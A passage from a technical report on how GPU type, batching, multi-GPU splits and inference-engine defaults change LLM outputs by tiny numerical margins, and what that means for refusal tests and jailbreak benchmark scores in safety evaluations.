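ReproFuse's remaining difference was a single token in Qwen3-4B's answer to a GSM8K problem. On the H100, the two best candidates for that token had equal scores, and the software broke the tie by taking the one with the lower number in the vocabulary. On the A100 and the L40S, the other candidate led by 0.0000038 nats. A lead of one nat makes a token about 2.7 times as probable as its rival. The final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

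Cooper and colleagues traced the difference back through the model. In the first layer, the multiplications that prepare the inputs for attention gave identical bits on all three GPUs. The H100's values first differed from the others in the attention step, by about 0.00000006. ReproFuse doesn't replace the attention kernel, and vLLM selects a different one for the H100. The difference grew through the later layers. Only one of the 381,426 tokens generated on this benchmark had a margin small enough for the difference to matter.

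The attention kernel also limits how closely results match across GPUs. Between the A100 and the L40S, the gap between the top two scores was identical to the last bit at 98.4% of 3.4 million positions, and at every position for two of the three models. Between these GPUs and the H100, it matched at only 9.6% of positions. ReproFuse therefore almost always produced the same tokens on the H100 as on the other two GPUs, but usually not the same bits. A test that compares only text would miss this difference, but it could affect a safety monitor that compares a probability with a threshold.

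### When a shift changes a token

Cooper and colleagues explain the results in the table by comparing each token's decision margin with the shift, which is how much that margin differs between two GPUs given the same preceding text. A token flips when the shift is large enough to reverse the order of the top two candidates.

The median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, so the best token was usually at least 50 times as probable as the next. About 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1 nats, and about one in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001. For margins this small, the chance of falling below a given value is roughly proportional to that value, at 0.06 to 0.17 per nat.

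The size of the shift between GPUs depends on the computation method. In BF16, the median shift was 0.063 nats. LayerCast reduced the median to 0.000018 nats between the A100 and the L40S, and to 0.000036 nats between these GPUs and the H100. With ReproFuse, the shift was usually zero between the A100 and the L40S, and the median shift between these GPUs and the H100 was 0.0000079 nats.

The following calculation is a rough illustration, not a result from the paper. It assumes a probability of 0.1 per nat near a tie and the median BF16 shift of 0.063 nats for every token in an answer.

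1. The chance that a token's margin is smaller than the shift is 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.0063.
2. The shift favors the second token half the time, so the chance of a flip is 0.00315, or about 0.3% per token.
3. The chance of at least one flip in 300 tokens is 1 − (1 − 0.00315)³⁰⁰, or about 61%.

With LayerCast's shift of 0.000018 nats, the chance is 0.00009% per token and about 0.03% over 300 tokens. Over 3,000 tokens it rises to about 0.3%, close to the rates in the LayerCast column.

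The calculation also shows why extra precision makes flips rarer but doesn't end them unless it reduces the shift to exactly zero. Making the shift ten times smaller makes flips about ten times rarer, but some margins are smaller still, and a long enough test will eventually reach one. LayerCast makes the shift more than a thousand times smaller but almost never removes it. The gap between the top two scores was bitwise equal at only 2% to 4% of positions.

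Two checks support the model. First, at the first token where two GPUs diverged, the median margin was 0.125 nats in BF16 and between 0.000011 and 0.000074 under LayerCast, so flips occurred at margins roughly as large as each method's shift could overcome. The BF16 median also equals one BF16 rounding step for scores between 16 and 32. Second, the researchers used the full range of measured margins and shifts to predict how many problems would diverge in each of the 18 cases with any divergence. The median prediction was 1.5 times the observed rate, across rates from 0.08% to 100%.

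The model treats each token as an independent draw, which is probably too simple, since longer answers did not diverge more often in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. If close calls cluster in certain answers, fewer answers will contain one than if they were spread evenly, and the model will predict too many divergences. This may partly explain why the predictions tend to be high.

For a refusal test, the important margin is often at the start of the answer. If the first token alone decided whether the model refused, the figures in the illustration would imply that about 0.3% of verdicts flip between GPUs in BF16, or one or two in a test of 500 prompts. But those margins were measured on mathematics and science questions. Near ties could be much more common in a test of borderline requests and almost absent from a test of blatantly harmful ones. An evaluator can measure the margins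 on a single GPU by saving the probabilities of the top two tokens, as Cooper and colleagues did, then rerun the prompts with the narrowest margins on the second platform.

### A date that looked like a hardware effect

One source of apparent divergence was the prompt rather than arithmetic. As described earlier, Llama 3.2's template inserts the date, so the model's input changes at midnight.

The effect can easily be mistaken for a difference between chips. Without it, the GPUs in the case behind the 37.6% figure given earlier would have agreed on every problem. The date also produced false differences between seeds on a single GPU, and it affected both ReproFuse and ordinary BF16. Of the three models, only Llama showed the problem, because the Qwen and DeepSeek templates have no date field. This could have made Llama look unusually sensitive to hardware.

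Cooper and colleagues fixed the date, which removes only this one difference. A more general precaution is to save the exact input tokens and check that they match before comparing outputs. This would also catch changes to a system prompt or a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

### What ReproFuse costs

ReproFuse was faster than LayerCast in all 36 combinations of model, benchmark and GPU. It ran 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. It is faster because it moves less data. When a model generates text for a small batch, much of the time goes into reading its weights from memory. LayerCast makes and reads temporary FP32 copies that are twice the size of the original weights. ReproFuse reads the BF16 weights and converts them inside the processor just before multiplying them. The L40S has the slowest memory of the three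 GPUs, so it benefits most.

These figures don't compare ReproFuse with ordinary BF16, which most evaluators use now. Cooper and colleagues chart the running times of both without stating a ratio, but we can estimate a limit from their timings for single layers. For the largest multiplication in each layer of Llama-3.2-3B, at a batch size of 32, ReproFuse took 205 microseconds on the H100. Any BF16 kernel has to read the same 100 megabytes of weights, which takes at least 50 microseconds at that GPU's memory speed. Ordinary BF16 could therefore be up to about four times faster for this step. On the L40S, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1.6 times.

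Reading long prompts slows down more than generating answers, because arithmetic limits its speed instead of memory. ReproFuse's kernels took 5.6 times as long as TF32 tensor cores for a typical prefill multiplication, compared with 2.4 times for decoding. The gap would be larger against BF16 tensor cores, which are faster than TF32. Safety tests with short prompts and long answers would therefore slow down less than tests that put long documents or agent transcripts into the prompt.

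Avoiding tensor cores also changes which GPU is the better choice. At a batch size of 32, the L40S was faster than the H100 on four of the five types of linear layer in Llama-3.2-3B, although the H100 is more expensive and more powerful for ordinary AI work. The L40S has more FP32 capacity outside its tensor cores, and small multiplications don't give the H100 enough parallel work to use its full capacity.

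### Beyond NVIDIA's GPUs

Cooper and colleagues tested three GPUs from one vendor, one at a time, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Large models need several GPUs, which adds sums whose order ReproFuse doesn't control. The researchers expect their method to work on any chip that implements standard FP32 arithmetic correctly, but they call agreement across vendors an open problem. Fuadi and colleagues found that an NVIDIA and an AMD chip matched when they bypassed the matrix units. This is encouraging, but a complete language model has many other operations that would also have to match.

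An inference system can give repeatable outputs on one GPU generation and still give different outputs on another. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system built to give identical outputs whenever someone reruns a request. Its outputs matched in every test on two H100 machines, with a slowdown of only 1.8%, but none matched between an A100 and an H100.

The same limit applies to chips that are deterministic by design. The compiler for Groq's accelerator, the LPU, schedules every clock cycle in advance, so no operation can finish early and change the order of a sum. Shanmugavelu and colleagues, some of whom worked for a Groq company, compared the LPU with an H100. For one operation that adds values into a table, the H100 took 161 microseconds with its deterministic method and 12.8 with its ordinary one, while the LPU took 12. A small neural network that classifies scientific papers ran about 30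 times faster on the LPU than on the H100. These timings suggest that a chip can be both repeatable and fast, but the tests did not include a language model. The researchers measured only the LPU's speed. They inferred its repeatability from its design and did not report comparing its outputs with the GPU's.

Gensyn, a company that works on training AI models across many people's computers, has gone further with a library called RepOps. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which computes different output numbers in parallel but adds the products within each one in sequence, so the order is the same on every GPU. It supported only FP32 and a single GPU, and its speed tests used only NVIDIA chips. Compared with standard FP32 software, inference took 58% longer for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on an A100, 98% longer for one with 8 billion on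 an A100 with more memory, and 218% longer for the smaller model on the older T4.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a later version, which they built to give identical bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. A fixed order of addition was not sufficient, and they had to settle three other differences:

- Some compilers turn a multiplication and an addition into one fused operation that rounds once, while others keep them separate and round twice. RepOps always keeps them separate.
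- Apple GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while the other chips keep them by default. RepOps replaces them with zero everywhere.
- Each platform's random number generator gives different numbers from the same seed. RepOps calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence, which also matters for evaluations that sample tokens at random.

RepOps and ReproFuse make opposite choices about fused operations. Each can give consistent results across the chips it supports, but their results may differ from each other in the last bit. Two evaluators who want identical bits therefore have to use the same software as well as the same standard.

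RepOps makes training much slower. Donaghy and colleagues used it to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on H100s. On one eight-GPU server, its BF16 kernels processed tokens 12.2 times more slowly than standard PyTorch. The version they used for the final model, which does much of its work with 8-bit integers, was 6.8 times slower on one server and 5.2 times slower on six. These figures are for training, so the slowdown for an evaluation could be different. The hardware they list doesn't include AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, which are the main alternatives to NVIDIA for large models.

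*CertiSum* instead makes results match on NVIDIA and AMD chips by preventing any rounding during the sum. A fixed order of addition can't make the two vendors agree in low-precision formats, because their matrix units round intermediate results differently. In the earlier example of adding 1 twice to 256, one more significant binary digit would have been enough to store 257, and both groupings would have given 258.

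The method works for MXFP4, a format that stores each number in 4 bits and gives every block of 32 numbers a shared scale. The numbers are so coarse that each product is a whole multiple of some small unit. FP32 has 24 significant binary digits, so it can hold any whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If the absolute values of the products in a sum add up to less than 2²⁴ units, FP32 holds every partial sum exactly, so the order of addition can't affect the result. CertiSum checks this condition with a quick upper estimate and exactly recomputes any output it can't confirm. In a training run of Qwen3-8B-Base on educational web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication outputs met the condition.

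They then trained this model for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, using one GPU and then four. The training loss, which measures prediction error, was bitwise identical on both vendors' chips at every step, and so were the final weights. With the vendors' own software, the losses differed from the first step onward, by a median of 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on computer code. For larger inputs on the MI350X, CertiSum made each training step take 12% to 61% longer than the same MXFP4 training without exact sums. Training with CertiSum was still at least as fast as ordinary BF16 training, because 4-bit arithmetic is much faster.

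CertiSum provides the strongest evidence so far that chips from two vendors can produce bit-for-bit identical results on a model of this size, but that evidence comes from training. Its test of generated text ran only on AMD GPUs, where all 32 answers stayed the same when the batch size and the number of GPUs changed. Without exact sums, one MXFP4 answer changed when the batch size grew from one to four, and all 32 changed when the researchers also split the model across four GPUs. To use CertiSum on a model released in BF16, an evaluator would first have to convert it to MXFP4. The conversion changes the model's weights, so the evaluation would no longer measure the original model.

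## Refusal tests run alone and in batches

The measurements so far used mathematics, science and programming questions. The tests in this section measured refusals, but they varied the batch size or the random seed instead of the type of chip. They are still relevant because changing the batch size, like changing the chip, can alter the order in which kernels add numbers. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, changing the batch size alone shifted token probabilities almost as much as changing the type and number of GPUs.

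In September 2025 Thinking Machines traced the effect to server load, because a busy server runs larger batches than an idle one. Someone who sends a prompt can't see or control the other requests. The problem also affects models served from TPUs and CPUs.

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large open-weight mixture-of-experts model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the next, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

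### How batch-invariant kernels work

Batch-invariant kernels have to fix the order of addition in three operations: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalization rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, which requires the sum of their squares. In a large batch, each core computes the sum for one token's list, and the order of addition doesn't depend on the batch size. When there are fewer tokens than cores, a fast kernel splits each list among several cores, which changes the order. The simplest fix is to keep each list on one core and leave the other cores idle. This adds little time because small batches finish quickly anyway.

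In matrix multiplication, the library may split the sums when the batch is small, or switch to another tensor-core instruction, which can add in a different order internally. For a single request, the fastest kernels often don't use tensor cores. Thinking Machines instead uses one configuration for every batch size, and reports a speed loss of about 20% compared with NVIDIA's library. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss on an H100. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, NVIDIA's library peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel at 194.

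Attention is the hardest of the three. For each new token, the model computes a weighted sum over all the earlier tokens, whose data it keeps in a cache. Kernels often divide this sum into as many parts as they need to fill the GPU, so 1,000 cached tokens might become four parts of 250 under one load and two parts of 500 under another. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

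The engine may also read a prompt all at once or in pieces. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens already in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If all 128 tokens arrive together, it needs only four and groups the sum differently. Writing the new tokens into the cache before attention starts solves this by keeping the layout the same.

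Repeatability makes inference slower. In Thinking Machines' test, one GPU running Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 short requests in 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, and in 42 seconds with batch-invariant kernels and an improved attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for the SGLang engine. With two of the attention kernels, the same model on an H200 took 24% to 46% longer in deterministic mode than in ordinary mode, and 34% longer on average. LMSYS also ran prompts 50 times each in varying batches. Ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while deterministic mode always produced the same output for a given prompt.

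The SGLang version also makes random sampling repeatable. It generates random noise from a seed, adds it to each token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. An evaluator can therefore collect many varied answers to each prompt, as Yuan and colleagues recommend, and later reproduce them all on the same setup.

### Why the answers can still differ between chips

Batch invariance gives repeatable results on one type of chip but doesn't make results match between two types, because their matrix units still round differently. Thinking Machines warns that another GPU or PyTorch version may return different values.

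In batch-invariant mode, vLLM may not use the same kernels on the A100 and the H100. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by monishver11 about a failed batch-invariance test, quotes the vLLM code that sets up this mode. On Blackwell GPUs and those of the A100's family, the code replaces the standard matrix multiplication with Triton kernels. On the H100, it instead adjusts the settings of NVIDIA's library. Two evaluators who used this version of the mode, one with an A100 and one with an H100, would have run different programs. ReproFuse, by contrast, uses the same instructions and divides each sum the same way on every GPU it supports.

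### Four studies of refusals and batching

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batching changes a model's decision to refuse. The paper combines four studies, mostly of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, run in vLLM with FP16 weights at temperature 0. The basic method is to run the same prompt under different batch conditions and compare the labels.

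Half of the task families cover safety, with harmful instructions, jailbreak prompts and questions that test for social bias. The other half are controls that test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The controls are needed because batching might affect all outputs equally, in which case changed refusals would not be evidence of an effect specific to safety.

The first study covered 31,410 scored responses from Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, at batch sizes from 1 to 32. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. A smaller repeat, on prompts chosen because they seemed sensitive, found the same pattern at higher rates (1.68% and 0.42%).

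Most of these changes were grading errors. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidate cases by hand and judged only 17 to be real changes in behavior, which implies a rate of about 0.16% over the full set. In many of the others, the model refused both times but in different words, and the automatic grader recognized only one of the refusals.

The correction also weakens the comparison between safety and capability. Rewording can make a grader that looks for refusal phrases mislabel a response, but it is less likely to affect a multiple-choice answer. If 27% of the changed safety labels reflected real changes, as in the hand review, the safety rate would fall from 0.51% to 0.14%, matching the capability rate. This is only an illustration, since the paper doesn't break down the 17 confirmed cases by type of task.

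A second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the safety skew disappeared, with safety labels changing 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The rate of safety flips varied widely by model, from 0.00% to 2.39%. In a test of 500 prompts, a rate of 0.16% would flip about one verdict, and 2.39% would flip about twelve.

The type of safety training did not predict which models were fragile, although 15 models are too few to rule out a link. A better predictor was how often batching changed a model's text at all, which correlated strongly with the rate of safety flips (r = 0.909). Part of this correlation is expected, because a consistent grader gives a different label only when the text differs. The measure is still practical because evaluators can compare texts without grading them.

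In the third study, Kadadekar tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the results. He kept the batch size at 8, varied the neighboring prompts in five ways and collected 14,250 records. He found no overall effect, but the test could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, so an effect as small as the 0.51% in the first study would have gone unnoticed. He could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the intended prompts had shared a batch, which makes a real effect harder to find.

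Of the 31 flips in this study that had a clear direction, 28 went from safe to unsafe (90%, 95% confidence interval 75% to 97%). In the 15-model study, however, changes toward refusal were more common, with 159 from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The direction seems to depend on the models and prompts, and 31 cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

In the last study, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases from the first study whose labels had appeared to change, using an H100 with vLLM 0.19.1. In ordinary mode, 22 labels flipped, all on safety prompts. In batch-invariant mode, no labels or text changed. This is good evidence that batch-dependent kernels caused these flips, but it doesn't show how common flips are, because Kadadekar chose the cases for their instability.

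### How far to trust the 0.16%

The corrected rate depends on one reviewer's judgment of 63 cases, with no second reviewer. Kadadekar is an independent researcher, and the paper appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Workshop papers are often preliminary. The 15-model study labeled responses by pattern matching, without the hand review that removed nearly three-quarters of the candidates in the first study, so its highest rate, 2.39%, may also be inflated.

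Other features of the tests could make 0.16% too low an estimate for current practice. The models ran in FP16, and batching might flip more refusals in BF16, which rounds more coarsely. The tests also exclude very large models and models spread over many GPUs. None of the four studies compares refusals on two types of chip, so 0.16% is at best weak evidence of the effect of changing chips.

Kadadekar advises evaluators to test refusals with the product's batch setting and kernels, include capability controls, and report rare flips separately from the overall score. Kadadekar ranks batching well below quantization, which a later section covers, as a source of changed behavior.

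### Comparison with ordinary variation in refusals

Refusals also vary when the batch size and chip stay the same. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Larsen ran every request 20 times on each model, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. All the models ran in vLLM 0.6.3 on an A100 with a batch size of 32. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku to label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

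Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers. The table shows the same share across the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
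| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with Kadadekar's, because they count a request if any of five answers has a different label. We can roughly convert them using another of Larsen's figures, the average share of the five answers that carry the most common label. For Llama at temperature 0, this share was 98.5%. It would have been 99.0% if all the unstable requests had split four to one, so about half must have split three to two. Four of the ten pairs of answers disagree in a four-to-one split, and six in a three-to-two split. Two single runs would therefore disagree on about 2.5% of requests.

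The same calculation gives roughly 2% to 6% for the four models at temperature 0 and 6% to 12% at temperature 1. Even the lowest rate is more than ten times Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16%. An evaluator who samples at random and compares one run on each of two chips would see many flipped verdicts even if the chips were identical. To detect a chip effect, the evaluator needs repeated runs on each chip as a baseline. A later section explains how to analyze them.

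The random seed can't explain the variation in the temperature 0 column, because greedy decoding doesn't use it. Larsen attributes the variation partly to floating-point differences in batched inference. Llama gave five identical greedy answers to 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The changes in wording usually didn't change the label. Among requests with differing answers, about one in five received more than one label for Llama and about one in ten for Qwen 2.5.

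Some of the flips came from the judge, Claude, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and so could label the same text differently each time. Among requests that got five identical greedy answers, the judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. If it was equally inconsistent on all of Qwen 2.5's answers, it would account for about 51 of the 81. It seems to account for few of Llama's flips.

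Even so, Larsen's rates at temperature 0 suggest that arithmetic alone may flip refusals more often than Kadadekar's rate of 0.16%. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Larsen's models are larger, and the three labels allow a flip between refusal and partial compliance that a two-label grader wouldn't count. Grouping partial compliance with refusal reduced the average flip rate across all 20 answers from 24.9% to 11.4%. Many of Larsen's requests are also borderline. For Llama, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable.

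The number of answers an evaluator needs per request depends on the temperature. When a larger Llama model judged Llama's answers, a single greedy answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, a single answer matched 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three matched 94.8%. Larsen recommends one answer per request under greedy decoding and more as the temperature rises.

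### Repeatable answers on a shared server

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues measured this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an H100. SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for a batch of eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

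Their alternative, LLM-42, keeps the ordinary kernels and checks the output afterwards:

1. The engine generates a few dozen tokens in the usual way, in whatever batch the server happens to be running.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a single pass that always processes the same number of tokens. Most kernels use the same order of addition for inputs of the same shape, so this pass gives the same result every time.
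3. If the two versions match, the engine releases the tokens. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first difference, takes the recomputed token at that position and continues from there.

The engine also replaces the cached data from the fast pass with data from the check. Otherwise a small numerical difference could remain in the cache and change a later token.

When one request in eleven had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request had to be, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. Gond and colleagues list evaluation runs and safety audits among the tasks that need repeatable output. The method would suit an evaluator who tests a model on a live server, because other users' requests would hardly slow down. It wouldn't make outputs match across two types of chip, because the check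 runs on each GPU's own kernels.

### Changing the number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels don't make outputs reproducible when the number of GPUs changes. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems in twelve configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. Ordinary BF16 gave twelve different outputs per problem, and batch-invariant kernels still gave 7.87 on average.

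With one GPU, all three batch sizes gave the same output. With two GPUs, the three outputs also matched each other, because adding two partial results gives the same total in either order, but they differed from the one-GPU output. With four or eight GPUs, the order of addition could change with the batch, so each of the six configurations could give its own output. That makes eight possible outputs, which explains the 7.87.

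Zhang and colleagues solve this with Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, which add partial results in fixed pairs. For a sum of four parts, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the kernels always compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). The grouping stays the same whether one GPU computes the whole sum, two GPUs take one pair each, or four GPUs take one part each. When these kernels were combined with batch-invariant kernels, each of the four models tested, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, gave the same output for a given problem in every configuration.

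The two methods together made Qwen3-8B 22% to 63% slower on four NVIDIA H20 GPUs. They would help an evaluator who has to split a model across more GPUs than before. The researchers ran the tests on two GPU types, the L40S and the RTX PRO 6000, but the counts compare configurations within one type.

In 2025 LMSYS reported that SGLang's deterministic mode worked on one or two GPUs but needed changes to run on more. *Batch Invariance*, in vLLM's documentation, now describes a fixed order for adding results from several GPUs. For the models vLLM has tested, this removes the effect of batch size as long as the number of GPUs stays the same, but changing that number would still change how the sums are grouped.

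### Chips with a deterministic mode

Support for these modes has spread well beyond the GPUs on which developers first tested them. An earlier version of vLLM's documentation required at least an H100-class GPU and listed only the H100, H200, B100 and B200. The table shows current support, including a separate vLLM plugin for Huawei's Ascend chips. The SGLang column comes from SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*.

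| Chips | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | SGLang's default attention kernel in deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | A100 generation and newer | FlashAttention 3 on Hopper and older; FlashInfer or Triton on Blackwell |
| AMD | Instinct MI200, MI300 and MI350 families | Triton |
| Intel GPUs | supported, with Triton attention | Intel's own kernel |
| Huawei Ascend | Atlas A2 and A3, through the plugin | an Ascend kernel is available |

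Neither engine's list includes Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. vLLM still labels its mode beta, although the tested models now include some as large as DeepSeek-V3.

When an evaluator changes chips, SGLang's defaults can also change the attention kernel, because the same command selects FlashAttention 3 on an H100 and Triton on an AMD GPU. Choosing Triton on both removes that software difference but is slower on NVIDIA's GPUs. In LMSYS's tests on an H200, deterministic mode took 45% to 55% longer than ordinary mode with Triton, compared with 27% to 36% longer with FlashAttention 3.

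## Jailbreak scores under different inference engines

Evaluators who move a test to another chip often have to change the inference engine too, because not every engine runs on every chip. If the score then changes, either the chip or the engine could be the cause. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr isolated the engine's effect. They ran their main tests on an NVIDIA H100, kept the weights and decoding settings the same, and changed only the engine. They used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, so neither random sampling nor batch size could explain a difference.

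The researchers compared five inference engines with Hugging Face's transformers, a general-purpose library that served as the reference. Three of the engines, vLLM, SGLang and LMDeploy, mainly serve many users at once. Many people use the other two, llama.cpp and Ollama, to run models on their own computers. The five models tested had 4 to 30 billion parameters, and two were reasoning models.

The largest gap was on GSM8K, the set of simpler mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that Yuan and colleagues also tested, scored 78.47% with transformers and 61.87% with Ollama, a difference of 16.6 percentage points, or 219 of the 1,319 problems.

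### The jailbreak test

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers have had trouble comparing jailbreak results even when the engine stays the same. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) attributes this partly to bugs in the test software, inconsistent assumptions about the attacker and undisclosed grading criteria. *JailbreakBench*, an attempt to standardize these tests, contains 100 kinds of harmful request in ten categories, a harmless request on the same topic for each, and a public collection of jailbreak prompts, which many earlier studies had withheld.

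Pape and colleagues used this benchmark to test DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. Llama scored exactly 2% with every engine. The table shows the results for the DeepSeek model.

| Engine | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| vLLM | 51.8% ± 1.1 |
| transformers | 48.9% ± 0.8 |
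| llama.cpp | 48.2% ± 0.7 |
| LMDeploy | 47.3% ± 0.7 |
| SGLang | 47.1% ± 1.3 |
| Ollama | 42.9% ± 0.3 |

The highest and lowest scores are 8.9 points apart. The ± figures come from 12 runs with different seeds, although greedy decoding doesn't use the seed. When the researchers ran GSM8K on another GPU, the L40, no engine's score varied between runs. The jailbreak scores probably vary between runs because GPT-4o-mini doesn't always give the same answer the same label, as happened with the judge in Larsen's study.

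The ± figures don't cover the uncertainty from using a limited set of prompts. The paper doesn't state how many prompts the test used or what kinds of attack they contained. If there was one prompt for each of the 100 harmful requests, the 8.9-point gap is about nine verdicts. The gap could come from nine verdicts that all changed in the same direction between vLLM and Ollama, which would happen about 0.4% of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way. It could also come from 20 changes in one direction and 11 in the other, and under the same assumption a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The second case is plausible for a reasoning model, whose answers almost always diverge somewhere. The paper reports only totals for this test, so readers can't tell which case applies.

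Ollama's low attack success rate may reflect a less capable model instead of a safer one. Its settings made the same model much worse at mathematics, and a model that reasons badly may also give fewer usable answers to harmful requests. If the model also gave fewer useful answers to the benchmark's harmless requests under Ollama, that would suggest the low rate came from reduced capability instead of more refusals.

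### Settings that an evaluator can correct

Pape and colleagues traced the largest gaps on GSM8K to two engine defaults. The first adds an extra start token. For many models, the template that formats the conversation already puts this special token at the beginning of the text. The researchers applied the template themselves and set Ollama to pass the prompt through unprocessed, but Ollama still added a start token, as did LMDeploy for the DeepSeek model. The models therefore probably received the token twice, which would have been rare in their training data. Qwen3-4B was unaffected because its template has no start token.

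JailbreakBench provides standard system prompts and chat templates, but an inference engine can still change the input after the evaluator has applied the template. An evaluator could easily miss the change, since it wouldn't show up in the saved text of the prompt. To detect it, the evaluator has to look at the tokens that reach the model.

The second default is Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared. In the usual form of this penalty, the engine divides a positive logit by 1.1, so a token with a logit of 20 drops to about 18.2. Its probability relative to a token that hasn't appeared falls to about one-sixth of what it was. This shift of 1.8 nats is almost 30 times the median shift of 0.063 nats that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPUs in BF16. The penalty is especially harmful in mathematics, where a solution must repeat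 the same numbers and symbols.

The researchers changed one setting at a time and measured the effect on GSM8K. The first three rows of the table show the results of correcting the two defaults, and the remaining rows show the results of changing how the engine does its calculations.

| Change | Engine | Llama 3.1 8B (points) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the extra start token | Ollama | +8.34 | +7.35 |
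| Remove the extra start token | LMDeploy | not tested | +4.70 |
| Turn off the repetition penalty | Ollama | +1.67 | +11.67 |
| Turn off prefix caching | llama.cpp, Ollama, SGLang, vLLM | −1.06 to +0.46 | −0.47 to +0.46 |
| Turn off CUDA graphs | SGLang, vLLM | 0 to +0.15 | 0 to +0.15 |
| Break ties as PyTorch does | LMDeploy | −0.45 | less than +0.1 |

Correcting the defaults may close most of the gap between the engines. If Ollama's two gains for Llama add up, Llama's score would rise from 74.3% to 84.3%, within the other four engines' range of 83.9% to 84.5%. Removing LMDeploy's extra token brought the DeepSeek model to 78.24%, the same score as with llama.cpp and SGLang. Adding Ollama's two gains for the DeepSeek model would give 80.9%, higher than with any other engine, so the two corrections probably fix some of the same wrong answers.

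The gains depend on the task. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, removing Ollama's start token raised Llama's score by 4.55 points. Turning off the penalty raised Llama's score by 2.02 points and the DeepSeek model's by only 1.52, compared with 11.67 on GSM8K.

The effect of these defaults persists under random sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, the DeepSeek model scored 61.7% on GSM8K with Ollama and 78.1% with transformers, almost the same gap as under greedy decoding. Averaging over many answers can't remove a consistent shift like this.

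The researchers didn't repeat the jailbreak test with corrected defaults, so the paper doesn't show how much of the 8.9-point spread would remain. They found neither default in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp or transformers, but the attack success rates for these four in the table of jailbreak scores still range from 47.1% to 51.8%. A spread of 4.7 points would therefore remain even if a corrected Ollama scored within that range. The cause could be numerical differences or another default that the researchers didn't find.

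### Numerical drift between engines

Two engines given the same tokens and decoding settings can still calculate slightly different logits. Pape and colleagues tested several possible causes.

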